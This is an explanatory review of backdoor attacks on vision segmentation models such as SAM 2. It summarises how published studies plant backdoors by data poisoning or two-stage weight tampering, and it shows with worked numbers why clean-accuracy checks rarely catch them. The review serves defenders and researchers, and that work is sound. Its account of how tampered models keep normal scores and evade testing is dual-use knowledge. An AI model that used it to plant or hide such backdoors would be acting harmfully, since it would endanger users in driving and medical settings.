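# Defences against backdoors in vision foundation models, and what clean-quality checks can detect

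## Vision foundation models, backdoors and the scores used to measure them

A vision foundation model is a large neural network that its makers train once on a very large collection of images and that other people reuse for many tasks, often after further training of their own. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine what it does. The network works normally on ordinary images and misbehaves only when an image carries the trigger, which is a pattern, object or condition that the attacker chose. A good test score on ordinary images therefore does not show that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

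Much of the recent work on this question concerns segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each object in an image. A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a point, box or rough mask, and returns the outline of the object at that place without naming it. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM, 2023) and its successor for video, SAM 2, are promptable. Both kinds have uses in driving and medicine, where a model that omits a pedestrian or a tumour when triggered could do serious harm.

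### The parts of the model, and why so many people share them

*SAM2-Aug* (2025), an adaptation of SAM 2 for planning radiotherapy, describes SAM's three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A prompt encoder turns the user's click, box or mask into numbers too. A mask decoder combines the two to produce the mask and a confidence score.

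*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) added a memory for video, so that the embedding of each frame also reflects earlier frames and prompts. It also added a small component that predicts whether the object is present in the frame, because objects in videos pass behind other things. An empty mask is therefore sometimes correct, which complicates measuring attacks that make objects disappear.

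The image encoder runs before any prompt arrives, and every prompt on that image uses the same embedding. Tampering with the encoder can therefore affect every user of the model, whatever they click on. Newer models depend on the encoder even more. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, takes short phrases such as "yellow school bus" as prompts, and its detector and video tracker share a single encoder.

Few organisations could train such a model themselves. The SAM 2 training set holds 35.5 million masks across 50,900 videos. Ravi and colleagues released the trained weights under a permissive licence, and specialists build on them. MedSAM2 and BioSAM2 are versions for medical images and video, and EdgeTAM is light enough to run on a phone. Meta's download page for SAM 3.1, a 2026 update, showed 79,176 downloads in one month and listed 12 models made by training it further. Other sites also distribute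 copies. The company Cubert hosts a byte-identical copy of SAM 3 for its own software (*SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)*). This is sensible, but it means that some users of SAM 3 never download it from Meta.

### Backdoors, triggers and adversarial examples

The idea of a backdoored network goes back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker, while losing less than 1% accuracy on clean images. Researchers later extended the attack from whole-image labels to semantic segmentation, where it typically relabels all pixels of a victim class, such as car, as a target class, such as road. In *BadSAM*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on a customised SAM. Their model segmented camouflaged animals and objects about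 as well as a clean one, but outlined the trigger instead when an image contained it.

Gu and colleagues framed the attack around the user's own acceptance test. The user has a set of held-out images and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches some level a\*. The attacker then has two aims:

- accuracy on the user's held-out images must be at least a\*;
- for every image x that carries the trigger, the output must differ from that of an honestly trained model.

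Attackers design backdoors to pass the clean-quality check, which tests the model on ordinary images without the trigger. The user's images don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor need not reduce the model's quality on them.

Backdoors and adversarial examples both produce a wrong output on an altered image, but only a backdoor requires tampering with the model. In an adversarial attack, the attacker takes an honestly trained network and searches for a small change to the input that fools it. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger, which can be as plain as a sticker. Replacing a backdoored file with the publisher's genuine one removes the backdoor, but the genuine model is as vulnerable to adversarial examples as it ever was. Some hybrid attacks, described in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer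 Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), need both a tampered model and a specially computed change to the input.

### Two ways in

One way to plant a backdoor is through the training images. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who supplies data but does not control the training. The attacker adds the trigger to a small fraction of the images and changes their labels so that the pixels of a car, for example, are labelled "road". The victim then trains the model on this data and unknowingly plants the backdoor.

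The other route is to publish altered weights. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, train the public SAM 2 weights further on a mixture of clean and triggered frames, and assume that the attacker then offers the result on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The attack needs little compute. On one small video dataset it took 167 minutes on a single server, compared with 98 minutes for ordinary further training. It is also plausible, since publishers in fields such as medicine often cannot release their training videos and release only the weights. BadSAM similarly assumes that the attacker offers a customised SAM and claims it does well where the original does badly. Abbasi and colleagues also consider attackers who edit the weights directly, without poisoned images.

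The two routes leave a defender with different evidence. Someone who trained on poisoned images can inspect those images, while someone who downloaded altered weights has only the weights and whatever the publisher wrote about them. Further training on one's own data does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign network to read Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

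### Overlap scores: IoU, mIoU and J&F

The standard measure of a mask is intersection over union (IoU). Let G be the set of pixels that truly belong to the object and P the set that the model marks:

IoU = (pixels in both P and G) / (pixels in P or G or both)

Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 95, of which 90 lie on the object and 5 on the background. The intersection is 90 and the union is 100 + 5 = 105, so the IoU is 90/105, or about 0.86. If a trigger is then added to the picture and the backdoored model returns an empty mask, the intersection is 0 and the union is 100, so the IoU is 0. A clean-quality check would record only the 0.86, because it uses pictures without the trigger.

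Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of several such values:

mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_N) / N

The N items averaged in mIoU depend on the field. In semantic segmentation they are usually classes, so a rare class such as train counts as much as road. In the SAM 2 study by Zhang and colleagues, they are video frames. mIoU figures from different kinds of study may therefore not be comparable.

Video benchmarks add a second score and average the two:

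J&F = (J + F) / 2

J is the mean IoU. F is meant to capture how well the predicted outline follows the true one, and it combines precision (the share of predicted pixels that are right) with recall (the share of true pixels that the model found):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A proper contour score uses only the pixels along the outline, but Zhang and colleagues print the formula with whole masks. In the example, that gives a precision of 90/95, a recall of 90/100, an F of about 0.92 and a J&F of about 0.89. With whole masks, F can never fall below IoU. Yet for the untampered SAM 2 with box prompts they report an mIoU of 0.902 and a J&F of 0.729, which would require an F of about 0.56, so their software presumably compared outlines. Their J&F figures are fine for comparing their own models with each other but unreliable for comparison with models from other papers.

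Backdoor studies in semantic segmentation report two mIoU scores. Lan and colleagues call the ordinary clean score, measured on unmodified test images, clean benign accuracy. Their poisoned benign accuracy is the mIoU on triggered images, excluding the victim pixels. If the victim class is cars, a model that misses every car in the test set can still have very high poisoned benign accuracy, because the score excludes car pixels.

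### Attack success rate, which has several meanings

The attack success rate (ASR) is meant to measure how often the trigger works. For image classification, it is simply the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. Segmentation allows more than one definition, and researchers have used different ones.

| Study | What counts as success | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues, for classification | a triggered image gets the target label | all triggered images |
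| Lan and colleagues, semantic segmentation | a victim-class pixel gets the target class | all victim-class pixels in the triggered images |
| Zhang and colleagues, SAM 2, when the attacker wants the object gone | a frame's mask is completely empty | all frames, every one of them triggered |
| Zhang and colleagues, SAM 2, when the attacker wants some other mask | no count; the score is the mean IoU with the attacker's mask | all frames, every one of them triggered |

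The pixel version of the score has become the norm for semantic segmentation. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) restates it as the probability that the model predicts the target class, given that the image carries the trigger and the pixel truly belongs to the victim class. The denominator still varies with the attack. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts all victim-class pixels for most of its attacks, but only the object's pixels when the attack targets a single object. When the attack makes a false object appear on an empty road, the paper counts only the region where that object should appear.

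These choices change the result a good deal. If the trigger erases 60 pixels of the 100-pixel object in the earlier example, the ASR is 60% by the pixel definition. By the empty-mask definition it is zero, and it would still be zero if only one pixel of the mask remained. The pixel definition is distorted by large objects. If a trigger erases one nearby car of 9,000 pixels and leaves ten distant cars of 100 pixels each untouched, the ASR is 90%, although ten of the eleven cars are still detected. A car that the model relabels as pavement when the attacker wanted road also counts as a failed attack, although the error could still endanger a driver.

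The headline ASRs are therefore not directly comparable. For erasing masks on a SAM 2 model, Zhang, Tian and colleagues report an ASR of 0.91, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues report up to 95.3%. The two studies use different datasets and triggers, and the first calculates ASR by counting pixels of a class while the second counts frames. Within the second study, the ASR also depends on the prompt. The same attack reached 95.3% with point prompts but 66.1% when the user supplied a full mask of the object in the first frame.

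Even an untampered model can have an ASR above zero, because some of its mistakes coincide with what the attacker wants. Lan and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.13% for a clean street-scene model. In the SAM 2 study, the clean model scored 2.1% with point prompts on one dataset, perhaps partly because a video model may properly return an empty mask when it predicts that the object is hidden. An ASR is therefore most informative when compared with that of a reference model, a trusted model given the same triggered images and prompts.

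Defences that flag suspicious images or models need their own scores, and two are common in the literature. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

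## Why a backdoored model keeps its normal segmentation accuracy

An attacker who plants a backdoor normally trains the model to give the planted output on images that carry the trigger and to keep its output unchanged on images that don't. The user's clean-quality check measures only the second behaviour. A competent attacker's model will therefore score well on it, so a good score is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the model.

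### Training for two goals at once

A neural network learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones. The loss for planting a backdoor has this general form:

loss = attack term + weight × quality term

The attack term is small when triggered images produce the attacker's output, and the quality term is small when clean images produce the normal output. The weight sets their relative importance.

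*BadEncoder* (2021) is an early example for image encoders. Its quality term compares the embedding of each clean image with the one from the original encoder, which requires neither labels nor knowledge of how the user will use the encoder. If the embeddings of clean images stay the same, whatever the user builds on them works as before. In one experiment, a classifier built on the original encoder got 76.14% of clean images right, and one built on the backdoored encoder got 76.18%. Without the quality term, accuracy fell to 50.08%, which most users would notice. The ASR also fell, from 99.73% to 9.09%, because the classifier built on the damaged encoder misclassified the examples that the triggered images were supposed to resemble. The attacker therefore had to preserve the encoder's quality to make the backdoor work, as well as to hide it. The attack can't produce a wrong label until the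 user trains a classifier on the encoder.

An attacker who only supplies poisoned images does not write the loss, but the victim's training loss still has two parts. Zhang, Tian and colleagues express it as the ordinary loss on the clean images plus the same loss on the triggered images with their false labels. The clean part is there because the victim is trying to train a good model. Since the poisoned images are usually a small minority, most of the training goes into ordinary accuracy. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) write a similar objective for *ConSeg*, a poisoning attack on semantic segmentation, with an explicit weight on the clean part.

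In the SAM 2 attack, Zhang, Sun and colleagues apply the two-goal loss first to the encoder and then to the decoder. In the encoder stage, the attack term pulls the embeddings of all triggered frames towards one fixed embedding, while the quality term keeps the embeddings of clean frames close to those of a clean reference encoder. In the decoder stage, the loss trains the decoder to output an empty mask for triggered frames and roughly the same mask as a reference decoder for clean frames. The researchers also trained models with only one stage to find out what each contributes.

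| SAM 2 model | Clean mIoU, point prompts | ASR, point prompts | Clean mIoU, box prompts | ASR, box prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder altered only | 0.389 | 94.4% | 0.726 | 94.5% |
| Decoder altered only | 0.512 | 3.9% | 0.784 | 0.0% |
| Encoder, then decoder | 0.556 | 93.0% | 0.852 | 92.2% |

Altering only the encoder produced a working backdoor but made the model segment badly. With point prompts, its clean mIoU was 0.389, against 0.642 for the untampered SAM 2. Adding the decoder stage raised the mIoU to 0.556 and lowered ASR by little more than one percentage point. Presumably the original decoder was fitted to the original embeddings, so small shifts in the embeddings of clean frames made its masks worse until the attacker trained it to match the altered encoder. The quality term did not restore all of the lost accuracy, since 0.556 is still well short of 0.642.

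Planting the backdoor and keeping ordinary segmentation accurate seem to compete little. Zhang, Sun and colleagues varied the weights in each stage between 0.5 and 2. With point prompts, the ASR stayed between 93% and 95% and the clean mIoU between 0.51 and 0.53. If planting the backdoor used up something that ordinary segmentation needed, this fourfold change in the balance should have moved at least one of these figures more.

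### Separate internal representations

A backdoored model can keep its normal accuracy if triggered and clean images differ somewhere in its internal representation, because training can then change its output on triggered images without changing its output on clean ones. For example, suppose a model computes two numbers, a and b, from each image, and b is 0 for every clean image. A clean model gives the image the score a, while a backdoored model gives it the score a + 10b. The two models give every clean image the same score, so no test on clean images can distinguish them. An attacker who can make an image with b = 1 raises its score in the backdoored model by 10.

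*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a backdoor can leave the behaviour of a linear model, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, unchanged on clean data. This happens when every clean sample is zero along some direction and the poisoned sample lies in that direction. One such sample can be enough to plant the backdoor. Real images rarely meet this condition. For data that don't, the paper proves that the gap between the average errors of the backdoored and clean models on clean data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training samples.

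The model also needs enough capacity to learn the backdoor alongside its normal task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines the memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a classifier can memorise on top of the correct rule. The kind of poisoning attack the paper analyses cannot succeed if this capacity is zero. If it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. Even without a measurement, the capacity of a model like SAM is probably well above zero.

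In a deep network the separation is only approximate, and one way to study it is through gradients. Write θ for the network's weights, f(x, θ) for its output on image x, and Δ for a small change in the weights. Then

f(x, θ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ) + ∇f(x, θ) · Δ

where ∇f, the gradient, is the direction in which changing the weights changes this output fastest. If Δ is perpendicular to the gradient, the last term is zero and the output on x stays as it was. An attacker can therefore leave clean outputs nearly untouched by changing the weights in directions perpendicular to the gradients of clean images. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, found that for most of the attacks they studied on image classifiers, the gradients of clean and triggered images tended towards the perpendicular. They also tested whether ordinary learning disturbs a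 backdoor. They trained a classifier on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean images alone for 100. Its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the ASR remained at 100%.

For SAM 2, Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's gradients on a clean frame and on its triggered version. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. They compared their two-stage attack with BadNets-style poisoning, which had failed on SAM 2, with an attack success rate of 3.5% for point prompts.

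| | BadNets-style poisoning | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and median cosine | 0.262 to 0.285 | −0.214 |
| Pairs with a negative cosine | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Pairs strongly aligned (above 0.2) or strongly opposed (below −0.2) | 66.2% aligned | 51.9% opposed |

The researchers conclude that the two-stage attack pushes the representations of clean and triggered frames apart, while BadNets-style training fits both in much the same way. That is plausible, but the gradient angle alone isn't enough to show it. A cosine of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues count about 70 degrees as close enough to perpendicular, and the BadNets attack worked perfectly on their classifier at angles between 71 and 79 degrees. A similar angle can therefore accompany a successful attack in one network and a failed one in another.

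The ablation is better evidence. Altering only the decoder gave an attack success rate of 3.9% with point prompts and 0% with box prompts. The decoder computes its mask from the embedding and the prompt, so if a triggered frame has nearly the same embedding as the clean frame, the decoder will return nearly the same mask. Training it to erase the triggered frame's mask would then damage the clean frame's mask too. Once the encoder gives triggered frames a distinct embedding, the decoder can treat them differently and still segment clean frames properly.

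An attacker may not need to alter a promptable model's encoder in a separate stage. Zhang, Tian and colleagues reliably erased masks in a SAM model by poisoning the training data. Part of the disagreement with the SAM 2 study may come from how that study defines attack success rate, since it counts only empty masks and ignores partial erasure.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also drew attention maps, which show the parts of an image that the encoder weighs most heavily. In the two-stage model, attention peaked sharply at the trigger in triggered frames, but lay on object boundaries and textured areas in the matching clean frames. The BadNets-style model's maps were almost the same for both kinds of frame. The maps cover only a handful of example images, and a region can attract attention without causing the output.

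Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested causation directly, in image classifiers built from attention layers. They took pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference between their internal activations. This gave one direction, r, that represents the trigger inside the network. They then removed that direction from the weight matrices that write into the network's main stream of activations:

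W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Here r has length 1, and the formula subtracts from each matrix W the part of its output that lies along r. Across 33 backdoored models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class. So in these networks most of the backdoor lay along a single direction that ordinary classification hardly used. One blended trigger, spread over the whole image, survived the removal on one dataset. The method requires knowing the trigger in advance, so the researchers do not offer it as a defence. The models were small-image classifiers, so the result is only suggestive for a segmentation encoder.

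### Errors confined to part of the picture

A backdoored classifier gives a triggered image one wrong label. A backdoored segmentation model can be wrong about one object and right about everything around it. Zhang, Tian and colleagues distinguish six kinds of attack on semantic segmentation:

| Kind | Example in a street scene |
|---|---|
| Object to object | the model labels a pedestrian as a car |
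| Object to background | the model labels a car as road, so the car disappears |
| Background to object | the model reports a car on an empty road |
| Background to background | the model labels the pavement as road |
| Single instance | only the car that carries the trigger disappears, and other cars stay |
| Conditional | a car disappears only if it is red and the trigger is present |

The categories overlap because a conditional attack also has to produce a particular error, such as labelling a car as road, and the condition determines when that happens. SAM doesn't assign classes, so the same researchers define attacks on it by whether the trigger distorts a mask, erases it or creates one where there is no object.

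All of these attacks can be highly reliable. On a dataset of driving images, the four attacks defined by class had ASRs between 0.91 and 0.98 across three models. Attacks on a single car reached about 0.9, and attacks that required a red car reached between 0.90 and 0.99. The red-car condition makes the attack harder to find by testing, because a tester who guessed the right trigger but put it on a blue car would see a good segmentation.

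A backdoored model also segments the rest of a triggered image accurately, because the attacker changes only the labels of the victim pixels in the poisoned training images. In one experiment on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Lan and colleagues made a model label 93% of car pixels as road. On the other pixels of the same triggered images, its mIoU was 71.19%, compared with 71.43% for a clean model.

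### Averages and rare triggers

A clean test set may contain a few images that set off the backdoor, perhaps because an object in them resembles the trigger. The resulting errors can be too few to noticeably lower the average score. Cityscapes, for example, has 19 classes and 500 validation images. Suppose a backdoored model labels every car as road in 5 of those images, which together contain 1% of all the car pixels.

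Let the test set contain 1,000,000 car pixels. Without the backdoor the model finds 950,000 of them and wrongly marks another 50,000 pixels as car. The union is 1,050,000, so

car IoU = 950,000 / 1,050,000 = 0.905

For simplicity, suppose that the model would otherwise have found all 10,000 car pixels in the five affected images. Losing them leaves the union unchanged, since they are still truly car:

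car IoU = 940,000 / 1,050,000 = 0.895

The car IoU has dropped by a little under 0.01. Because mIoU averages 19 classes, this lowers the mIoU by 0.0095 / 19, or about 0.0005. The road class also loses some IoU because it gains 10,000 false pixels, but the effect is smaller still because road covers much more of a street scene. Missing every car in five street scenes would therefore change the mIoU only in the fourth decimal place. Ordinary variation is larger. In Lan and colleagues' results for their simplest attack, the clean mIoU varied by as much as 0.006 as they changed the share of poisoned images, with no steady trend.

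Because mIoU gives each class the same weight, mislabelling a given number of pixels lowers it more when they belong to a rare class. If trains appear in only ten test images, with equal numbers of pixels, and the model misses the train in one of them, the train IoU drops by up to 0.1 and the mIoU by about 0.005. Rare classes are also harder to attack through poisoned data. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues relabelled different objects as road, the ASR was 0.94 for cars, 0.41 for riders and 0.01 for trains. They attribute the low ASR for trains to the small number of trains in the training set.

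In practice a test set will probably not contain the trigger at all. Suppose that something that activates the backdoor occurs naturally in 1 image in 100,000, and that the user tests the model on 5,000 independent images. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A user who wanted a 95% chance of including one would need about 300,000 images. Even then, finding it would require looking at individual results. Suppose that the score is a mean over images, each with a value between 0 and 1. In the 5,000-image test, one completely ruined image lowers the mean by at most 1/5,000, which is 0.0002.

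The calculation is different for video because neighbouring frames are not independent. If the 5,000 images are frames from 50 videos of 100 frames each, an object that triggers the backdoor will probably stay in view for many frames. One ruined video could lower the mean by up to 0.02, which is large enough to notice. But if the object appears in 1 video in 100,000, the chance that any of the 50 contains it is about 0.05%.

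These figures assume a rare trigger, but some researchers have used ordinary objects. Zhang, Sun and colleagues planted backdoors in SAM 2 that respond to a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues used a motorcycle cut out of a street scene to make riders disappear. Replacing it with other motorcycles, including some from a different dataset, left the ASR almost unchanged at 94%. If any motorcycle works, the backdoor should also act on clean test images that contain both a motorcycle and a rider, and the rider IoU should fall. The paper's main comparison cannot show whether this happened, because it compares the attack's clean mIoU with that of other attacks and not with that of an untampered model. A backdoor triggered by a common object is easier to notice, especially for a user who checks the IoU of each class separately.

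## Running a clean-quality check and reading its result

Some backdoored models score lower on clean images than an untampered model, and a user with a trusted model for comparison can sometimes see the difference. In the published results, however, the drop is often too small to notice, and it is about as large when the backdoor fails as when it works. The check is still worth running because it takes little effort and catches bad models and clumsy tampering.

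### How to run the check

The user needs a trusted reference model, and the right one depends on what the publisher claims. If the suspect file is supposed to be an unmodified copy of SAM 2, the reference is Meta's own file. The two should return the same masks on every image, apart from small rounding differences. Any larger difference shows that the claim is false, even if the mIoUs agree. If the publisher trained the model further, some differences are normal, and the best reference is a copy of the public model that the user has trained in the same way on trusted images.

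1. Collect test images from the setting where the model will be used, with true masks from people the user trusts. The publisher's own test images are a poor choice, since an attacker can train the model to do well on them.
2. Fix the prompts. A script can place each point by a rule, for example on the pixel of the true mask that lies furthest from its edge, and both models must get the same points.
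3. Run both models with the same image size and software, and record the IoU for every image and every class.
4. Subtract the suspect's IoU from the reference's IoU on each image, and average the differences.
5. Sort the images and the classes by the size of the difference, and look at the worst ones.

The last step matters because the average may barely change even when the model fails badly on one class or a few images. The user can also measure the overlap between the two models' masks. This needs no true masks, so it can be done on thousands of unlabelled images, where a rare failure is more likely to appear.

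### Allowing for chance

A small difference may depend on which images happened to be in the test. Let dᵢ be the reference's IoU minus the suspect's on image i, d̄ the mean of these differences, s their standard deviation and n the number of images. The true average difference then probably lies within

d̄ ± 2 × s / √n

Subtracting image by image helps because hard images are hard for both models. Suppose the user tests 50 videos, and the reference averages 0.642 and the suspect 0.596. Each model's scores vary between videos with a standard deviation of 0.20. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a margin of 2 × √(0.20²/50 + 0.20²/50) = 0.08, so the drop of 0.046 could be chance. If the differences on the same video have a standard deviation of only 0.08, the margin is 2 × 0.08/√50 = 0.023, and the drop is unlikely to be chance. For video, n should be the number of videos, not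 frames.

This calculation shows only that the two models differ. Two honest training runs also produce different models, because training involves random choices. To measure how much honest models differ, the user has to train several and compare them with one another.

### Clean scores of backdoored SAM 2 models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured clean scores on two video collections, DAVIS, which has 150 short videos, and LVOS, which has 720 longer ones. They used four kinds of trigger and planted each in two ways, by ordinary poisoning, which failed on SAM 2, and by their two-stage method, which worked. The failed backdoors are useful for comparison, because those models went through similar training on poisoned frames and came out without a working backdoor. These are the DAVIS results for a simple patch trigger:

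| SAM 2 model | mIoU, point prompts | J&F, point prompts | ASR, point prompts | mIoU, mask prompts | ASR, mask prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.642 | 0.526 | 2.1% | 0.909 | 0.0% |
| Backdoor failed | 0.548 | 0.368 | 3.5% | 0.891 | 0.0% |
| Backdoor worked | 0.556 | 0.377 | 93.0% | 0.895 | 48.3% |

With point prompts, the model with the working backdoor scored 0.086 lower in mIoU and 0.149 lower in J&F than the clean model, a drop that a user with the clean model to compare against would notice. The researchers say the attack largely preserves clean quality, but they support this mostly by comparing the backdoored model with the failed backdoors, whose scores had also fallen.

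The loss depended heavily on the type of prompt. With mask prompts, where the user supplies the object's full outline in the first frame, the same model lost only 0.014 in mIoU. Its J&F still fell from 0.740 to 0.643, so the outlines probably got worse even though the overlap barely changed. A user who tests SAM 2 only with mask prompts and only with mIoU would see almost nothing wrong. Point prompts give the model much less information, so they are a better test.

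The drop in clean quality didn't distinguish the working backdoor from the failed one. The model with the working backdoor had slightly better clean quality, at 0.556 against 0.548, and the same was true in 19 of the 24 comparisons across triggers, datasets and prompt types. This is probably because the two-stage method trains the model to imitate a clean reference on clean frames, and ordinary poisoning does not.

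It is also unclear how much of the drop the tampering caused. The researchers trained a clean reference model for as long as the attacked ones, but they do not make clear whether the scores labelled "clean" come from that model or from Meta's original weights. If they come from Meta's weights, the further training alone could account for part of the drop.

### Clean scores in semantic segmentation

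Zhang, Tian and colleagues measured much smaller drops in most of their models. They worked mainly with BDD100K, a collection of varied driving images, and tested three segmentation networks. PSPNet and DeepLabV3 are older designs, and ConvNeXt-T is a more modern one. The ASR was at least 0.90 for every backdoored model in this table:

| Clean mIoU on BDD100K | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
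| No backdoor | 0.6321 | 0.5888 | 0.6062 |
| Car becomes person | 0.6265 | 0.5053 | 0.5743 |
| Car becomes road | 0.6310 | 0.5784 | 0.5790 |
| Road becomes car | 0.6260 | 0.4976 | 0.5873 |
| Pavement becomes road | 0.6282 | 0.4909 | 0.5743 |

The backdoored ConvNeXt-T, which labels 94% of car pixels as road, scored only 0.0011 below the clean model. This was the smallest drop, and ConvNeXt-T is the modern network. PSPNet lost 0.0835 with the backdoor that labels cars as people. A clean-quality check may therefore detect an attack in one network but miss the same attack in another.

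A drop of 0.0011 is well within ordinary variation. The researchers also trained ConvNeXt-T models with the same victim class, car, and different target classes. All the backdoors worked, with an ASR above 0.90, and the clean mIoUs ranged from 0.6147 to 0.6421. The model that labels cars as sky scored highest, above the clean model's 0.6321, so a user choosing between those two by clean score would have picked the backdoored one.

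As with SAM 2, a failed backdoor could reduce clean quality more than a working one. The attempt to make the model label trains as road had an attack success rate of 0.014 and left a clean mIoU of 0.6185, compared with 0.6310 for the successful attack on cars.

For their attacks on SAM, the same researchers report that the victim model keeps its quality, but the only results they published are the ASRs, between 0.91 and 0.92. Without clean scores from before and after the attack, a reader cannot tell whether a clean-quality check would have caught these models.

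Neither group published clean scores for individual images or classes, so these studies don't show whether a finer comparison would have caught some of the models that the averages miss.

### A pass threshold of 0.05

Suppose a user rejects any model whose mIoU is more than 0.05 below the reference's. Applied to the two studies, the rule gives these results:

| Test | Working backdoors rejected | Failed backdoors rejected |
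|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, DAVIS, point prompts | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| SAM 2, DAVIS, box prompts | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SAM 2, DAVIS, mask prompts | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| SAM 2, LVOS, point prompts | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| SAM 2, LVOS, box prompts | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SAM 2, LVOS, mask prompts | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| BDD100K, ConvNeXt-T | 0 of 4 | none in the main comparison |
| BDD100K, PSPNet | 3 of 4 | none in the main comparison |
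| BDD100K, DeepLabV3 | 0 of 4 | none in the main comparison |

The rule rejects the model in 12 of the 36 tests with a working backdoor and passes it in the other 24. One SAM 2 model lost exactly 0.050 and just passes. With point prompts on DAVIS, the rule passes the model with the highest ASR, 95.3%. On SAM 2, it rejects 9 of 24 working backdoors and 10 of 24 failed ones, so it does not distinguish working backdoors from failed ones.

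A stricter threshold of 0.02 would catch a few more models, rejecting 6 of the 12 on BDD100K but still none of the ConvNeXt-T models. It is also smaller than the spread between the ConvNeXt-T models that differ only in the target class, so it would probably reject some models without backdoors too.

Using several prompt types helps more. Rejecting a SAM 2 model that fails the 0.05 rule with any of the three prompt types catches 7 of the 8 working backdoors. Using J&F instead of mIoU also helps, raising the number of tests that catch a working backdoor from 9 to 15 of 24. But both changes catch exactly as many failed backdoors as working ones, which suggests the rule mostly detects that someone has trained the model further on a small dataset. Honest specialists also do this, and neither study measured how often the rule would reject their models.

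The effect of such a test on a user's confidence is easy to calculate. Suppose that 1 in 100 models of some kind has a backdoor, that the rule rejects a third of those, as in the 36 tests, and that it also rejects 5% of honest models. The 1% and the 5% are only illustrative. The probability that a model that passes has a backdoor is

(0.01 × 2/3) / (0.01 × 2/3 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.007

Passing the test therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.7%. Failing it raises the probability to about 6%, so most rejected models would have no backdoor.

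### Other causes of a drop

Ordinary further training can raise or lower the score. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a backdoored SAM 2 further on clean images, its mIoU rose from 0.556 to 0.784 with point prompts and fell from 0.852 to 0.804 with box prompts, while the backdoor kept working. Someone who checked only one prompt type could mistake this harmless training for a repair, based on the point score, or for damage, based on the box score.

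Scores also depend on the dataset. The clean ConvNeXt-T scored 0.7832 on Cityscapes and 0.6321 on BDD100K. That gap of 0.15 exceeds the largest drop in the BDD100K table above, which is 0.10. A publisher's score on one dataset is therefore not a valid reference for the user's own images.

Smaller versions of a model also tend to score lower. With box prompts, the same two-stage backdoor had almost the same ASR in EdgeTAM, the light version of SAM 2 for phones, as in SAM 2 (92.1% against 92.2%). But the clean mIoU was 0.738 in EdgeTAM and 0.852 in SAM 2. Since the backdoor worked about equally well in both, most of that gap presumably comes from the smaller network. A user who compares a compressed model with the full-size original will see a drop whether or not anyone has tampered with the compressed one.

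Training settings can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a paper on language models, describes a detector that compares weights instead of scores. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step). Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Clean scores have no equally simple correction, so a user who finds a drop should ask the publisher how they trained the model and, if possible, repeat the training.

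### Comparing outputs instead of accuracy

Two models can have the same accuracy and still behave differently on individual images, and recent work uses this to detect backdoors. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer authority that orders a model from a training service and wants to know whether the service added a backdoor. The authority knows the training data and recipe, so it can train its own models for comparison. The backdoors make a classifier assign a class to an unrelated kind of natural image, such as labelling pictures of fruit "horse". The backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones.

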